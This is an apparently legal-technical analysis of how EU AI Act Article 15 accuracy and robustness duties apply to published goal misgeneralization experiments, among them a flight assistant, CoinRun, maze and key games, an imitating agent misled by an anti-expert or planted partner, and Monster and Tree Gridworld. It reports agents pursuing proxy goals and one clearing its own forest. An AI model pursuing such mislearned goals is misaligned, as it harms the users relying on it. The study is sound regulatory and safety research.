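A measure also has to be known. Once competitors routinely use a technique, a provider who ignores it will struggle to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Until the harmonised standards on accuracy and robustness are ready, evidence that a measure is known has to come from ordinary industry practice and official advice such as AESIA's guide.

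### The four verdicts

The answers lead to one of four verdicts, and a case can receive different ones under the accuracy and robustness duties.

- Outside the duty: Article 15 doesn't apply to the system, or the failure appeared in a setting that the stated purpose excludes.
- Pass: the duty applies and the provider met it. The metric may have held, or the provider could not have foreseen the trigger, or no known measure would have prevented the failure at acceptable cost.
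- Breach: the duty applies to the system as the provider actually sold it, and the known facts show that the provider fell short.
- Breach under stated conditions: the provider would fall short if certain assumptions hold, and the verdict lists them.

A research agent is currently outside the duty, but it can get a second verdict that assumes someone sells it for a high-risk use. Every verdict except "outside the duty" also assumes that the high-risk requirements already apply. Outright breaches will be rare in the published cases, because researchers seldom know what a provider promised or declared.

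### Alice's flights

Shah and colleagues' flight assistant is simple enough to show the whole procedure. Alice's weights on cost, stops and night flying are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learned 1, −5 and 2. The table shows the second of Alice's two past bookings, and then an invented choice that the assistant faces later.

| Flight on offer | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
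|---|---|---|
| Second booking: non-stop, night, cost 8 (Alice's choice) | −11 | 10 |
| Second booking: one stop, night, cost 5 | −13 | 2 |
| Second booking: one stop, day, cost 7 | −12 | 2 |
| Invented choice: non-stop, day, cost 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Invented choice: non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets also lead to Alice's flight in the second booking. But in the invented choice, the assistant books the expensive night flight, whereas Alice would have taken the cheap daytime one.

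Algebra shows why Alice's bookings could not prevent this. Let *c*, *s* and *n* be the weights on cost, stops and night flying. Each time, she chose one flight over two others, which gives four inequalities. For example, she chose the night flight at cost 8 over the one-stop day flight at cost 7, so 8*c* + *n* must be at least 7*c* + *s*, which means *s* is at most *c* + *n*. Two of the four inequalities are the same, and together they require only that *s* is no greater than any of 3*c*, *n* − *c* and *n* + *c*. Any weights with a large enough penalty for stops (a sufficiently negative *s*) satisfy this, whether they favour cheap flights or expensive ones. Alice took the only non-stop flight both times, so her choices revealed very little about her other preferences.

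The duty does not cover the assistant, because booking flights for a consumer is not an Annex III use and the assistant has no safety function. The Commission can add this use to Annex III, though it would have little reason to. Suppose it did, and a company sold the assistant with the promise that it books the flight you would have chosen, on any route. The promised purpose would then cover the invented choice.

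Shah and colleagues measure the assistant by the share of lists on which it picks the flight Alice would pick. Suppose the company set a threshold of 95 per cent, tested only lists with one non-stop flight and similar fares, and declared the assistant's score of 100 per cent. In use, 30 of every 100 lists offer a cheap non-stop flight by day and an expensive one at night. The assistant gets all of those wrong and the rest right, so its score falls to 70 per cent.

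The problem arises when a route has two non-stop flights. The airline's data are correct and no component has failed, so the robustness duty applies only under the wider reading of "error". The accuracy duty doesn't depend on that reading. A list with two non-stop flights was foreseeable to anyone who has looked at a timetable for a busy route.

The company could easily have prevented this. Showing the assistant Alice's answer to the invented choice would have added the condition that 3*c* is at least 9*c* + *n*, which means *n* is at most −6*c*. The learned weights fail that condition, since 2 is more than −6. One extra booking would not have taught the assistant everything, because weights of −1, −5 and 2 pass every test so far and still rank night flights higher when fares are equal. The company could also have let the assistant ask Alice when different sets of weights led to different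 choices. If the assistant had to ask unless every set led to the same choice, it would ask about every pair of non-stop flights that differed in fare or time of day, but Alice needs only a few seconds to answer.

This case breaches both duties if the assistant is in scope and the company made that promise and declared that figure. The robustness breach also depends on "error" having its wider meaning. The next table keeps the assistant and its weights the same and changes only the tests or the stated purpose.

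| Stated purpose | Lists used in testing | Score declared | Score in use, within the purpose | Accuracy duty | Robustness duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any route | One non-stop flight, similar fares | 100% | 70% | Breach under stated conditions | Breach under stated conditions |
| Any route | Same mix as in use | 70% | 70% | Pass on the declaration, breach under stated conditions on the level | Breach under stated conditions |
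| One non-stop flight, fares less than 2 apart | One non-stop flight, similar fares | 100% | 100% | Pass; the invented choice is outside the duty | The invented choice is outside the duty |

Realistic tests make the declaration accurate, but the assistant still books the wrong flights. The company now knows that the assistant scores below the threshold the company set. It could have set the threshold at 65 per cent instead, but it would have trouble defending that as appropriate when one more booking would have prevented the failure.

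The narrower purpose has to cover only routes with a single non-stop flight and fares less than 2 apart, because only then do both sets of weights always score the non-stop flight highest. Without the limit on fares, the assistant could be offered a non-stop day flight for 7 and a one-stop night flight for 15. It would score them 7 and 12 and book the night flight, although Alice would score them −7 and −23. A company could sell an assistant limited to both conditions, but customers could do the same job with a filter for non-stop flights. If the company's advertisements still promised the right flight on any route, the wider purpose would apply again.

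## Game agents that chase a usual position or a familiar cue

Some of the earliest demonstrations of goal misgeneralization used small video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained one agent to collect coins, two to find objects in mazes and one to open chests. In each game, something else accompanied the reward during training, and the agent followed that when the two were later separated. These games are far from any regulated product, but researchers have tested them more thoroughly than most real systems, so the five questions about scope, purpose, metric, trigger and prevention are easier to answer for them.

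### The coin game and its replications

The coin game, CoinRun, randomly generates a new layout of enemies and obstacles for each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which it started at the left and the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In test levels with the coin at a random reachable spot, the agent generally ran past it. It kept running right even when the researchers made the end wall passable, so it had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin or the wall.

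They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of levels made the failure much rarer, and moving it in more levels made the failure rarer still.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often their agent would hit an invisible coin. The agent missed coins less often than this estimate implied, even when it was trained without any moved coins. It may therefore not have been completely indifferent to them.

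Shah and colleagues found less sign of this when they repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm. They trained agents from 10 random starting points and tested them over 1,000 attempts at a level. Agents trained with the coin at the end scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible. But agents trained with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere, even in parts of the level where they had never seen one. In videos the team published, the agent trained only with coins at the end keeps dodging monsters until time runs out and scores zero.

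Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report the most precise figures, from tests of their trained agents on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Untrained baseline that only moves or jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
| ACE agent, no human help | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, one human choice | 71.70% |

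The trained agent beat the baseline by less than 4 percentage points, and that lead probably came from having learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. So an agent can collect the coin in 59 per cent of levels without aiming for it. These rates aren't comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

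The agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward, and ACE, a proprietary algorithm, then produced two candidate goals, which amounted to getting the coin and getting to the right. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For the second version, a person picked which of two images showed the correct goal. Even this second version missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

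### What an average conceals

Nobody sold the coin agent, so the duty does not apply to it. But suppose a company sells the same agent to waterworks as a safety component that finds and closes leaking valves. Annex III lists safety components in the water supply. The leak takes the place of the coin, and in training it was always at the last valve.

The company has to declare an accuracy figure, and the obvious metric is the share of levels in which the agent gets the coin. This figure is a weighted average. If *q* is the share of levels with a moved coin, *u* the success rate with the coin in its usual place and *m* the success rate with a moved coin, then

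accuracy = (1 − *q*) × *u* + *q* × *m*.

Let *m* be 59 per cent, roughly what Armstrong and colleagues measured. The value of *u*, 99.9 per cent, and the shares of moved coins in the table are assumptions. The table gives the number of failures in 10,000 levels.

| Share of moved coins | Failures, coin at the end | Failures, coin moved | Accuracy | Failures that involve a moved coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
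| 0% | 10 | 0 | 99.9% | none |
| 2% | 10 | 82 | 99.1% | 89% |
| 10% | 9 | 410 | 95.8% | 98% |
| 30% | 7 | 1,230 | 87.6% | 99% |

When the coin has moved in one level in ten, the agent still scores almost 96 per cent overall, although it fails in 41 per cent of those levels and almost never in the others. The average score can't fall by more than the share of unusual levels, however badly the agent does in them. If the coin had moved in only 2 per cent of levels, an agent that failed in all of them would still score 97.9 per cent.

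Small tests may also miss the problem, even if they are realistic. Suppose the company tests the agent on 100 levels, drawn from a mix in which 2 per cent of coins have moved. Each level then has a 0.82 per cent chance of containing a moved coin that the agent misses, so the test has a 44 per cent chance of containing no such failure. The company would do better to test levels with moved coins separately and declare two figures.

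Marklund and colleagues note that Langosco and colleagues set no threshold for low reward. For the accuracy duty, the accuracy figure the company declared can serve as the threshold. If the company declared 99.9 per cent and a tenth of the leaks are in unusual places, the agent falls about 4 percentage points short.

### The verdict on the coin agent

If the stated purpose covers only coins at the end of the level, the agent meets the accuracy rule, because it does what the company declared under the conditions the company specified. If the purpose covers coins anywhere but the company tested only coins at the end, the agent breaches the rule when either enough coins move for its score to fall clearly below the declared figure, or the company can't defend the lower level of accuracy as appropriate.

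The narrow purpose gives the company less protection under the robustness duty. Paragraph 4 of Article 15 concerns things that go wrong in the system or its environment. If a company could exclude all of them by describing only normal conditions, the paragraph would cover almost nothing. Customers of the narrow flight assistant could see from the list of flights whether they could use it, but a waterworks can't choose where its pipes leak. The failure would be outside the duty only if the company screened out levels with moved coins or gave users a practical way to do so.

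Nolte and colleagues summarise robustness and cybersecurity together as resilience against "performance disruptions", and a fall from 99.9 to 59 per cent is a serious disruption. Even so, the duty applies only if "error" is given its wider reading, or if "inconsistencies" in the environment include a coin out of its usual place.

Developers can easily foresee that the coin will move, because the position of an agent's target is among the first things a tester would vary. Prevention also required few resources. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, which the game generates automatically, and a training run took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The duty first applies in December 2027, more than five years after they published the result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe training on randomly varied situations, known as domain randomization, as the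 standard technique for complex environments.

Calling this hindsight would not be a good defence for the company, even though the CoinRun levels already varied in layout, enemies and obstacles without preventing the failure. The failure depends on where the coin is, and the defence would be good only if it depended on some obscure feature of the background.

A fail-safe would have been a poor substitute for better training. Part of the agent's network, called the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference, while the end of the level raised them sharply. An alarm based on these estimates would not have gone off when the agent left the coin behind.

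The agent would breach the robustness rule if moved coins are foreseeable in use, "error" or "inconsistencies" has the wider meaning, and the company trained the agent only on levels with the coin at the end.

### A corner and a pile of keys

In one of the mazes, the agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, but put it in a random spot during the test. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so it had learned to seek a position instead of the cheese.

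Varying the cheese's position slightly was not enough. The researchers trained further agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged that region. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents still relied on location until it was quite large. A company that moved the cheese by a square or two could claim to have taken a measure, but a test with cheese all over the maze would have shown that it hadn't worked. Placing the cheese at random throughout the maze would have been just as easy, because the original game already does so. The verdicts are therefore the same as for the coin agent, on the same conditions.

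In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still pursued keys as a goal in themselves, going out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to pick up the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of those it already had.

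Whether this agent breaches the accuracy duty depends largely on the metric. Suppose the company declares the share of available chests that the agent has opened when time runs out. An agent that wastes time on keys but still opens most of the chests may stay close to the declared figure. The detours would show up in a metric that rewards speed. If the company's customers need the chests opened promptly, a metric that ignores time doesn't reflect the intended purpose. The agent breaches the accuracy duty if its purpose covers levels with many keys, speed matters, and the company declared a figure from levels with few keys.

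The agent would also breach the robustness rules under stated conditions. A change from a shortage of keys to a surplus is ordinary, and the company could have trained the agent on both. But levels with a surplus would need to make up a larger share of training than the 2 per cent of changed levels that helped in CoinRun. In a similar game built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training kept producing agents that overvalued keys until about 10 per cent of the training levels had a surplus of them.

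### The yellow line

The second maze is the hard case because its training did not determine the right behaviour. In training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. For the test, Langosco and colleagues replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there, so it usually followed colour rather than shape. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

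Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that even "colour" is too loose a description of the cue. The agent receives each image as separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow consists of red and green, so the agent can find a yellow line by its red or green component alone. When agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a green line, instead of a red one, many chose the line, which looked like a preference for shape. Others still chose the gem, although their training had differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a training run.

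Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice of component is arbitrary and explains much of the behaviour. In their simplest version, though, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in how it chose between the gem and the red line. Agents also don't always favour colour. Brown and Young found that shape mattered more in their mazes.

The verdict depends on what the company wrote about the product.

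| Stated purpose | Right object in the test | Accuracy duty | Robustness duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds lines of any colour | Red line | Breach under stated conditions | Breach under stated conditions |
| Finds yellow objects of any shape | Yellow gem | Pass, if the declared figure is no higher than 89% | Pass |
| Finds yellow lines | Neither | Outside the duty | Outside the duty, unless mazes without a yellow line are foreseeable |

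The top row lists breaches on the assumption that the company tested only yellow lines and declared the resulting score. The robustness breach also depends on the wider reading of "error". A promise to find lines of any colour makes red lines foreseeable, and the company could have added some to the training mazes. In the bottom row, if a maze might contain no yellow line, the agent should stop or report that it found nothing. Going to the gem instead would be a robustness failure.

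If the company promised only that the agent "finds the target", its accuracy couldn't be measured because the promise doesn't define a correct answer. It seems fair to hold this vagueness against the company, which chose the wording and could have tested the agent on other objects, but Article 15 doesn't say to do so.

If the company updates its product by repeating the same training with a new seed, the new agent may do equally well on yellow lines but prefer a different object than the old one did when there is no yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Paragraph 1 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, so the company should repeat its tests with unfamiliar objects after each retraining, at least if its stated purpose covers such objects.

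Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found a more ordinary defect. When the original game shrank its images for the agent, lines became invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. Paragraph 4 would cover this as a fault in the system even on the narrow reading. The defect can't fully explain the agent's choice, because the first agent they trained after correcting the images still preferred the gem.

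### Training on the levels that go worst

Domain randomization prevents misgeneralization only if the levels that reveal it come up often enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied minimax-regret training, which looks for such levels automatically. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. Ordinary training raises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax-regret training, a second program, the adversary, picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep that maximum low.

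In the earlier example, coins are moved in 1 per cent of training levels and the tolerated gap is 0.02. If an agent that ignores moved coins loses 0.8 in those levels, its average loss is 0.008, which is within the tolerance, so ordinary training may accept it. Its worst-case regret is 0.8, 40 times the tolerance, so minimax-regret training has to reject it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score in use is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of levels it meets. The proof has two steps:

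1. The adversary could have chosen any level that the agent meets in use, so the agent's regret in use can't exceed its worst-case regret.
2. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly. The lowest achievable worst case is therefore zero, and the agent's regret in use is at most ε.

The theorem assumes that the adversary can reach the revealing levels and that the reward is correct on them. The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of the level, because there may then be no policy that plays every level perfectly.

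The researchers tested the method in three maze games. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second, and the third was their version of Keys and Chests. Revealing levels made up between 0.001 and 10 per cent of the training levels, with some runs at zero and 100 per cent for comparison. In the corner game, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of such levels to produce agents that went for the cheese, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent and some with less. In the dish game, ordinary training needed only about 1 per cent. The researchers had made the dish unusually prominent by encoding its position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once. When they encoded both once, ordinary training worked better with rare revealing levels, so the size of the advantage depends partly on how they built the game.

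The method fell short of the theorem in several ways. The best possible score in a level is unknown in real training, so the adversary has to estimate it, for example from the best score the agent has reached there. This estimate was poor in Keys and Chests, because agents rarely opened many chests by chance when chests were scarce. The more advanced of the two adversaries, which edits levels as well as replaying them, then did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers gave it the exact best score, it worked at every nonzero share of revealing levels that they tried. Some agents in the corner game also missed the cheese in certain places, even though they found it elsewhere.

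Extremely rare levels also remained a problem, because an adversary can't replay a level that never comes up, and the edits in the main experiments didn't turn ordinary levels into revealing ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, the method worked even if none of the original training levels were revealing.

It matters that the adversary looks for regret, not just low scores. In the corner game, adversaries that looked for low scores filled most of their stock with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agent learned nothing from these because no policy could have done better.

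In the corner and dish games, a regret-based run took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for ordinary training. If a wrong goal could cause serious harm, this extra time would hardly be grossly disproportionate. But the method can do worse than ordinary training in a small maze, so it is not yet part of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider would therefore probably not breach the robustness duty today by leaving it out. ACE is even less likely to be required, because it is proprietary and Armstrong and colleagues demonstrated it on only one game.

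If regret-based training becomes reliable and common, "as resilient as possible" will require more of providers. At present a provider can argue that nobody thought of a particular coin position. That argument would be much weaker once providers routinely used an adversary to search every level their simulator can produce. Adding unusual levels to the training data is a simpler remedy, but the 2025 results show that the share needed varies from game to game. A provider who adds 2 per cent because that was enough in CoinRun still has to test the agent separately on unusual levels.

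Such a search would not settle the yellow line case, because someone would first have to decide whether to reward the agent for reaching the red line or the yellow gem.

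## Agents misled by a partner or by their own success

In the coin, cheese and key games, researchers created a new setting by rearranging a level. An agent can also face a new setting because another player misleads it or its own actions change its surroundings. Article 15(4) requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems", and has a separate rule on feedback loops. These provisions probably fit such cases better than they fit the rearranged levels.

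### An agent that learns by following

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to pick up a route from another player, an ability they call cultural transmission (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). The agent moves through a simulated landscape with hills, obstacles and coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a cycle that the game picks at random and doesn't reveal, though it can go in either direction. The first sphere always earns 1 point. After that, each correct sphere earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, and after a mistake the agent continues as if it had just started.

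Guessing seldom works, because a random cycle through *n* spheres is right with probability 2/(*n* − 1)!, or 1 in 12 for five spheres. The researchers therefore added an expert bot that followed the correct order. The bot vanished and reappeared at random during an episode, so the agent had to remember the route. An extra training signal made the agent's network predict the bot's position, which kept it tracking the bot.

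The training software also adjusted the difficulty of the worlds. It used a measure of how much the agent gained from the bot's presence. If *E* is the bot's score, and *F*, *H* and *S* are the agent's scores with the bot present throughout, for the first half and not at all, then

transmission score = ½ × (*F* − *S*)/*E* + ½ × (*H* − *S*)/*E*.

An agent that only follows scores about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers perfectly scores about 1. An agent that works out every order by itself scores about 0, however many points it earns, because the bot doesn't help it.

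As a side effect, an agent in a small, flat world that never got harder learned to follow the bot, then to remember, and finally to test orders by itself. Its transmission score fell back towards 0 while its points kept rising. When the software enlarged the world as the agent improved, the agent never learned to test orders by itself. For the final agent, the software kept the transmission score between 0.75 and 0.85, which kept the agent dependent on the bot.

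### What happens with a bad guide

Bhoopchand and colleagues had the bot show a wrong route for half an episode and then disappear, and the agent kept repeating that route. They classed this as a misgeneralized objective and called it unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, a later version of the paper, reports the same behaviour. Most demonstrations of goal misgeneralization come from experiments designed to produce it, but this one involved "no coaxing at all", according to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the work of Shah and colleagues.

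Shah and colleagues kept the same agent but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere next. They kept the partner present throughout and ran each pairing 100 times in worlds with five spheres. The last column of the table applies the game's rules to ten visits.

| Situation | What happened | Points for ten visits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the expert | It did about as well as the expert | 10 |
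| The agent follows the anti-expert | Its score was clearly negative | −8 |
| An agent does nothing or moves at random | It would usually score 0 or 1 | It rarely gets that far |

The −8 consists of 1 point for the first sphere and nine penalties. Following the anti-expert is therefore far worse than acting at random.

The agent receives its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem, but it apparently did not use it. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron in the agent's network that becomes active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, whether the sphere added a point or took one away. This finding fits the agent's behaviour, but a single neuron is weak evidence because the network may register rewards elsewhere.

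Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent be capable of pursuing the intended goal, which is less clear here. The agent can't solve the task without the bot. To succeed beside an anti-expert, it would have to find the order by trial and error, but they list only moving around and imitating as its capabilities. The experiment in the small world suggests that similar training can produce the missing skill, but nobody showed that a little tuning would elicit that skill in this agent. However, the agent can certainly stand still, which would have avoided nearly all the penalties. Goal misgeneralization is therefore the better label, though it is less certain than for the coin agent.

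### A broken partner

Suppose a company sells the agent to waterworks as a safety component that closes valves after a pipe bursts. The correct order for closing the valves differs from one burst to the next, and an older controller from another manufacturer demonstrates it. A wrong order raises the pressure, and the agent receives this reading from a gauge, much as it received penalties in the game.

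Whether the agent breaches the accuracy duty depends on how the company described the product. If the company promised that the agent closes valves in the right order, but tested it only beside working controllers, the agent breaches the duty once controllers fail often enough to pull its score clearly below the declared figure. If the company promised only that the agent repeats what the controller shows, the agent fulfils its purpose even when the controller is wrong. The company shouldn't declare the transmission score as its accuracy metric, because an agent that never needed help would score 0.

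The robustness duty applies more clearly to this case than to the coin agent's. A controller that shows the wrong order has made an error even in the narrowest sense, whereas a moved coin came under the duty only on a wide reading of "error" or "inconsistencies". The agent also meets the controller's error by interacting with another system. The words "in particular" introduce an example and don't limit the duty to errors that interaction causes, which answers a possible objection from the company that the controller failed by itself.

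The company could foresee the problem, because every controller fails sometimes. It is less certain that training could prevent it. Bhoopchand and colleagues hypothesize that adding clumsy experts, and experts with other objectives, would teach the agent whom to copy. This would be easy to try, since their software already varied the bot's speed and absences, and a wrong order would be one more setting.

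A fail-safe is more dependable here than for the coin agent, because this agent receives a penalty at every wrong step. The coin agent gave no sign of trouble when it ran past the coin. A rule that stops the agent after two penalties in a row would end the run with the anti-expert at a score of −1 instead of −8. Article 15(4) lists fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness, so a company that left out such a simple rule would have little defence. The agent would breach the robustness duty if the company neither taught it to deal with wrong controllers nor gave it a way to stop.

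If the company had run ordinary robustness tests with only clumsy partners, it could have wrongly concluded that its agent copes well with bad partners in general. When Bhoopchand and colleagues added random noise to the expert's movements, the agent still learned and remembered the route until the noise exceeded 30 per cent, although it had never encountered noise in training.

The partner may also be doing a different job correctly. Suppose the controller is closing valves for maintenance in another part of the network, and the agent copies it. The controller has made no error, so the narrow reading does not cover the case. The company would breach the duty only if "error" includes the agent's own wrong result, or if a mismatch between the two machines' tasks is an "inconsistency" in the environment. Reading "inconsistency" that way seems natural enough, but no court has confirmed it.

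### A planted partner

Now suppose that an attacker installs the controller, intending the agent to copy a harmful order. The agent behaves exactly as before, but the case now falls under paragraph 5, which covers attacks by unauthorised third parties. The attacker exploits the agent's habit of following as a vulnerability.

Paragraph 5 also requires measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make a model err. That description is wide enough to include a machine that openly closes the wrong valves, although researchers usually use the term for something very different, a familiar input with a small change that people may not notice.

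Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by asking whether it would disappear if something other than an AI model did the same job. Here the answer depends on the replacement. A program with a fixed list of valve sequences would ignore the planted controller, but a simple program that copies its neighbour would be fooled too. The test is therefore inconclusive when the weakness lies in the task of imitation itself. Paragraph 5 can still apply, because its first sentence covers system vulnerabilities of any kind.

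The company's duties depend on which paragraph applies. Paragraph 4 requires both technical and organisational measures, such as a rule that only inspected controllers may guide the agent. Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, and Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether it implies organisational ones. A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act can also support a claim to meet the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers, but not the robustness requirements.

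| Why the partner shows the wrong order | Standard that applies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It has broken down | As resilient as possible (paragraph 4) | Breach if the company provided neither suitable training nor a way to stop |
| It is doing another job | As resilient as possible (paragraph 4) | The same, if "error" has its wider meaning or the mismatch is an "inconsistency" |
| An attacker planted it | Resilient, with solutions appropriate to the risks (paragraph 5) | Breach if an attack was a realistic risk and the company took no adequate technical measure |

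A company focused on attackers might have the agent check a digital signature before it follows a controller. This would keep out a stranger's machine, but a genuine controller that has broken down would still have a valid signature. Stopping after repeated penalties helps in all three situations, even if the agent doesn't know why its partner is wrong.

The feedback-loop rule does not apply to this agent. Nolte and colleagues take the rule to cover only systems that keep updating their parameters. This agent remembers a route during an episode, but its parameters stay fixed.

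### Shields after the monsters have gone

In the second case, the agent causes the change itself. Monster Gridworld is a game on a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points in a collision, and both the monster and the shield are destroyed. A good player collects shields while monsters remain and then switches to apples.

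Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all in 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in 25-step episodes. Later in a long episode, trained agents have often destroyed every monster, which makes shields useless. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields anyway and got fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

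Agents trained on short episodes pursued the wrong goal only partly. Once the monsters had gone, they shifted somewhat towards apples, though less than agents trained on longer episodes. In training they had earned points for apples and never for shields, so the training data contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart.

If the agent were a product, it might be a machine that repairs pumps in a waterworks. The apples would correspond to broken pumps, the monsters to leaks that damage the machine, and the shields to sealing kits. After closing every leak, the machine would keep fetching kits, leaving pumps broken.

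Article 15(1) requires such a system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine does 95 per cent as well as the best possible machine during the first 25 steps and 70 per cent as well afterwards. Over 200 steps its average is (25 × 95 + 175 × 70)/200, or about 73 per cent. Whether this counts as inconsistent depends on the period over which the company measures performance.

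If the machine restarts after every burst, each run gives about 73 per cent. The results hardly vary between runs, so the machine is consistent in the statistical sense that Nolte and colleagues suggest, although its performance drops within each run. But if it works without restarting, the first 25 steps correspond to its first days in service and the rest to its remaining working life. It then performs well at first and worse from then on, which is inconsistent in any ordinary sense of the word. Paragraph 1 is better read as comparing performance over the periods for which customers use the system. Otherwise a company could hide a decline by averaging over long enough runs.

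The accuracy duty is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on what "consistently" means. If the company measured 95 per cent in short tests and declared that figure for a machine that runs eight times as long, the declaration is wrong.

The robustness duty is harder to apply here than it was to the broken controller. A waterworks without leaks contains no error, fault or inconsistency, and the machine produced this state by doing its job. The absence of leaks is hardly one of the "unexpected situations" that Recital 75 mentions, because the company built the machine to close them. The case falls within paragraph 4 only on the wider reading of "error", which includes the machine's own wrong choices.

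On that reading the company has almost no excuse. Anyone could foresee that the leaks would end, and the company could have fixed the problem by training on longer episodes. Shah and colleagues trained every group for at least 3 billion steps, whether its episodes lasted 25 steps or 100, so longer episodes did not raise the minimum amount of training. The machine would breach the accuracy duty if its purpose covers long runs and the company declared the short-run figure. The robustness breach also requires the wider reading.

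### An agent that cuts down its forest

The agent in Tree Gridworld never stops learning. It earns 1 point for each tree it chops, on a grid that holds up to ten trees. New trees grow by themselves, but more slowly when few are left. When *n* trees are standing, and *n* is less than ten, the chance of a new one is

0.3 × log(1 + *n*)/log(11),

with a minimum of one in a million.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
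|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 24.3% | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 17.3% | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

Cutting the forest from nine trees to one slows its growth to a little under a third of the earlier rate, and cutting the last tree slows it by a further factor of almost 87,000. An agent that gradually learns to chop faster therefore gets little warning before the forest collapses.

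At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped any trees. Getting better at chopping always increased its reward during this period, so its experience was equally consistent with the goal of chopping as fast as possible and the goal of chopping at a rate the forest could sustain. As its skill grew, it sought out trees even when only one to three remained, and it cleared most of its grids completely. Its reward then stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to spare trees when few were left, and it usually left six to nine standing. Shah and colleagues saw the same sequence in other runs. When they set the minimum growth rate to zero, the forest never grew back.

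The recovery is weaker evidence of self-correction than it looks, because the agent was learning on 256 copies of the grid at once. Even if every copy had been bare, a tree would have appeared on one of them about every 3,900 steps. A single system in the real world would have to wait about a million steps for its next chance to learn.

### Is felling a tree a biased output?

Suppose a company sells a controller that draws water from ten wells and keeps learning while in use. The company intends it to protect the supply during droughts, and the wells refill at the rates in the table. The feedback-loop rule in Article 15(4) applies if the controller's decisions are "possibly biased outputs" that affect its later inputs.

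Most of this wording fits. The Act counts decisions that influence physical or virtual environments as outputs, and drawing water is such a decision. Drawing water also changes what the controller later observes and learns from. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes such a loop, in which decisions alter future training data, as in the lending example. The controller's loop is more severe because dry wells leave the controller with almost nothing to learn from.

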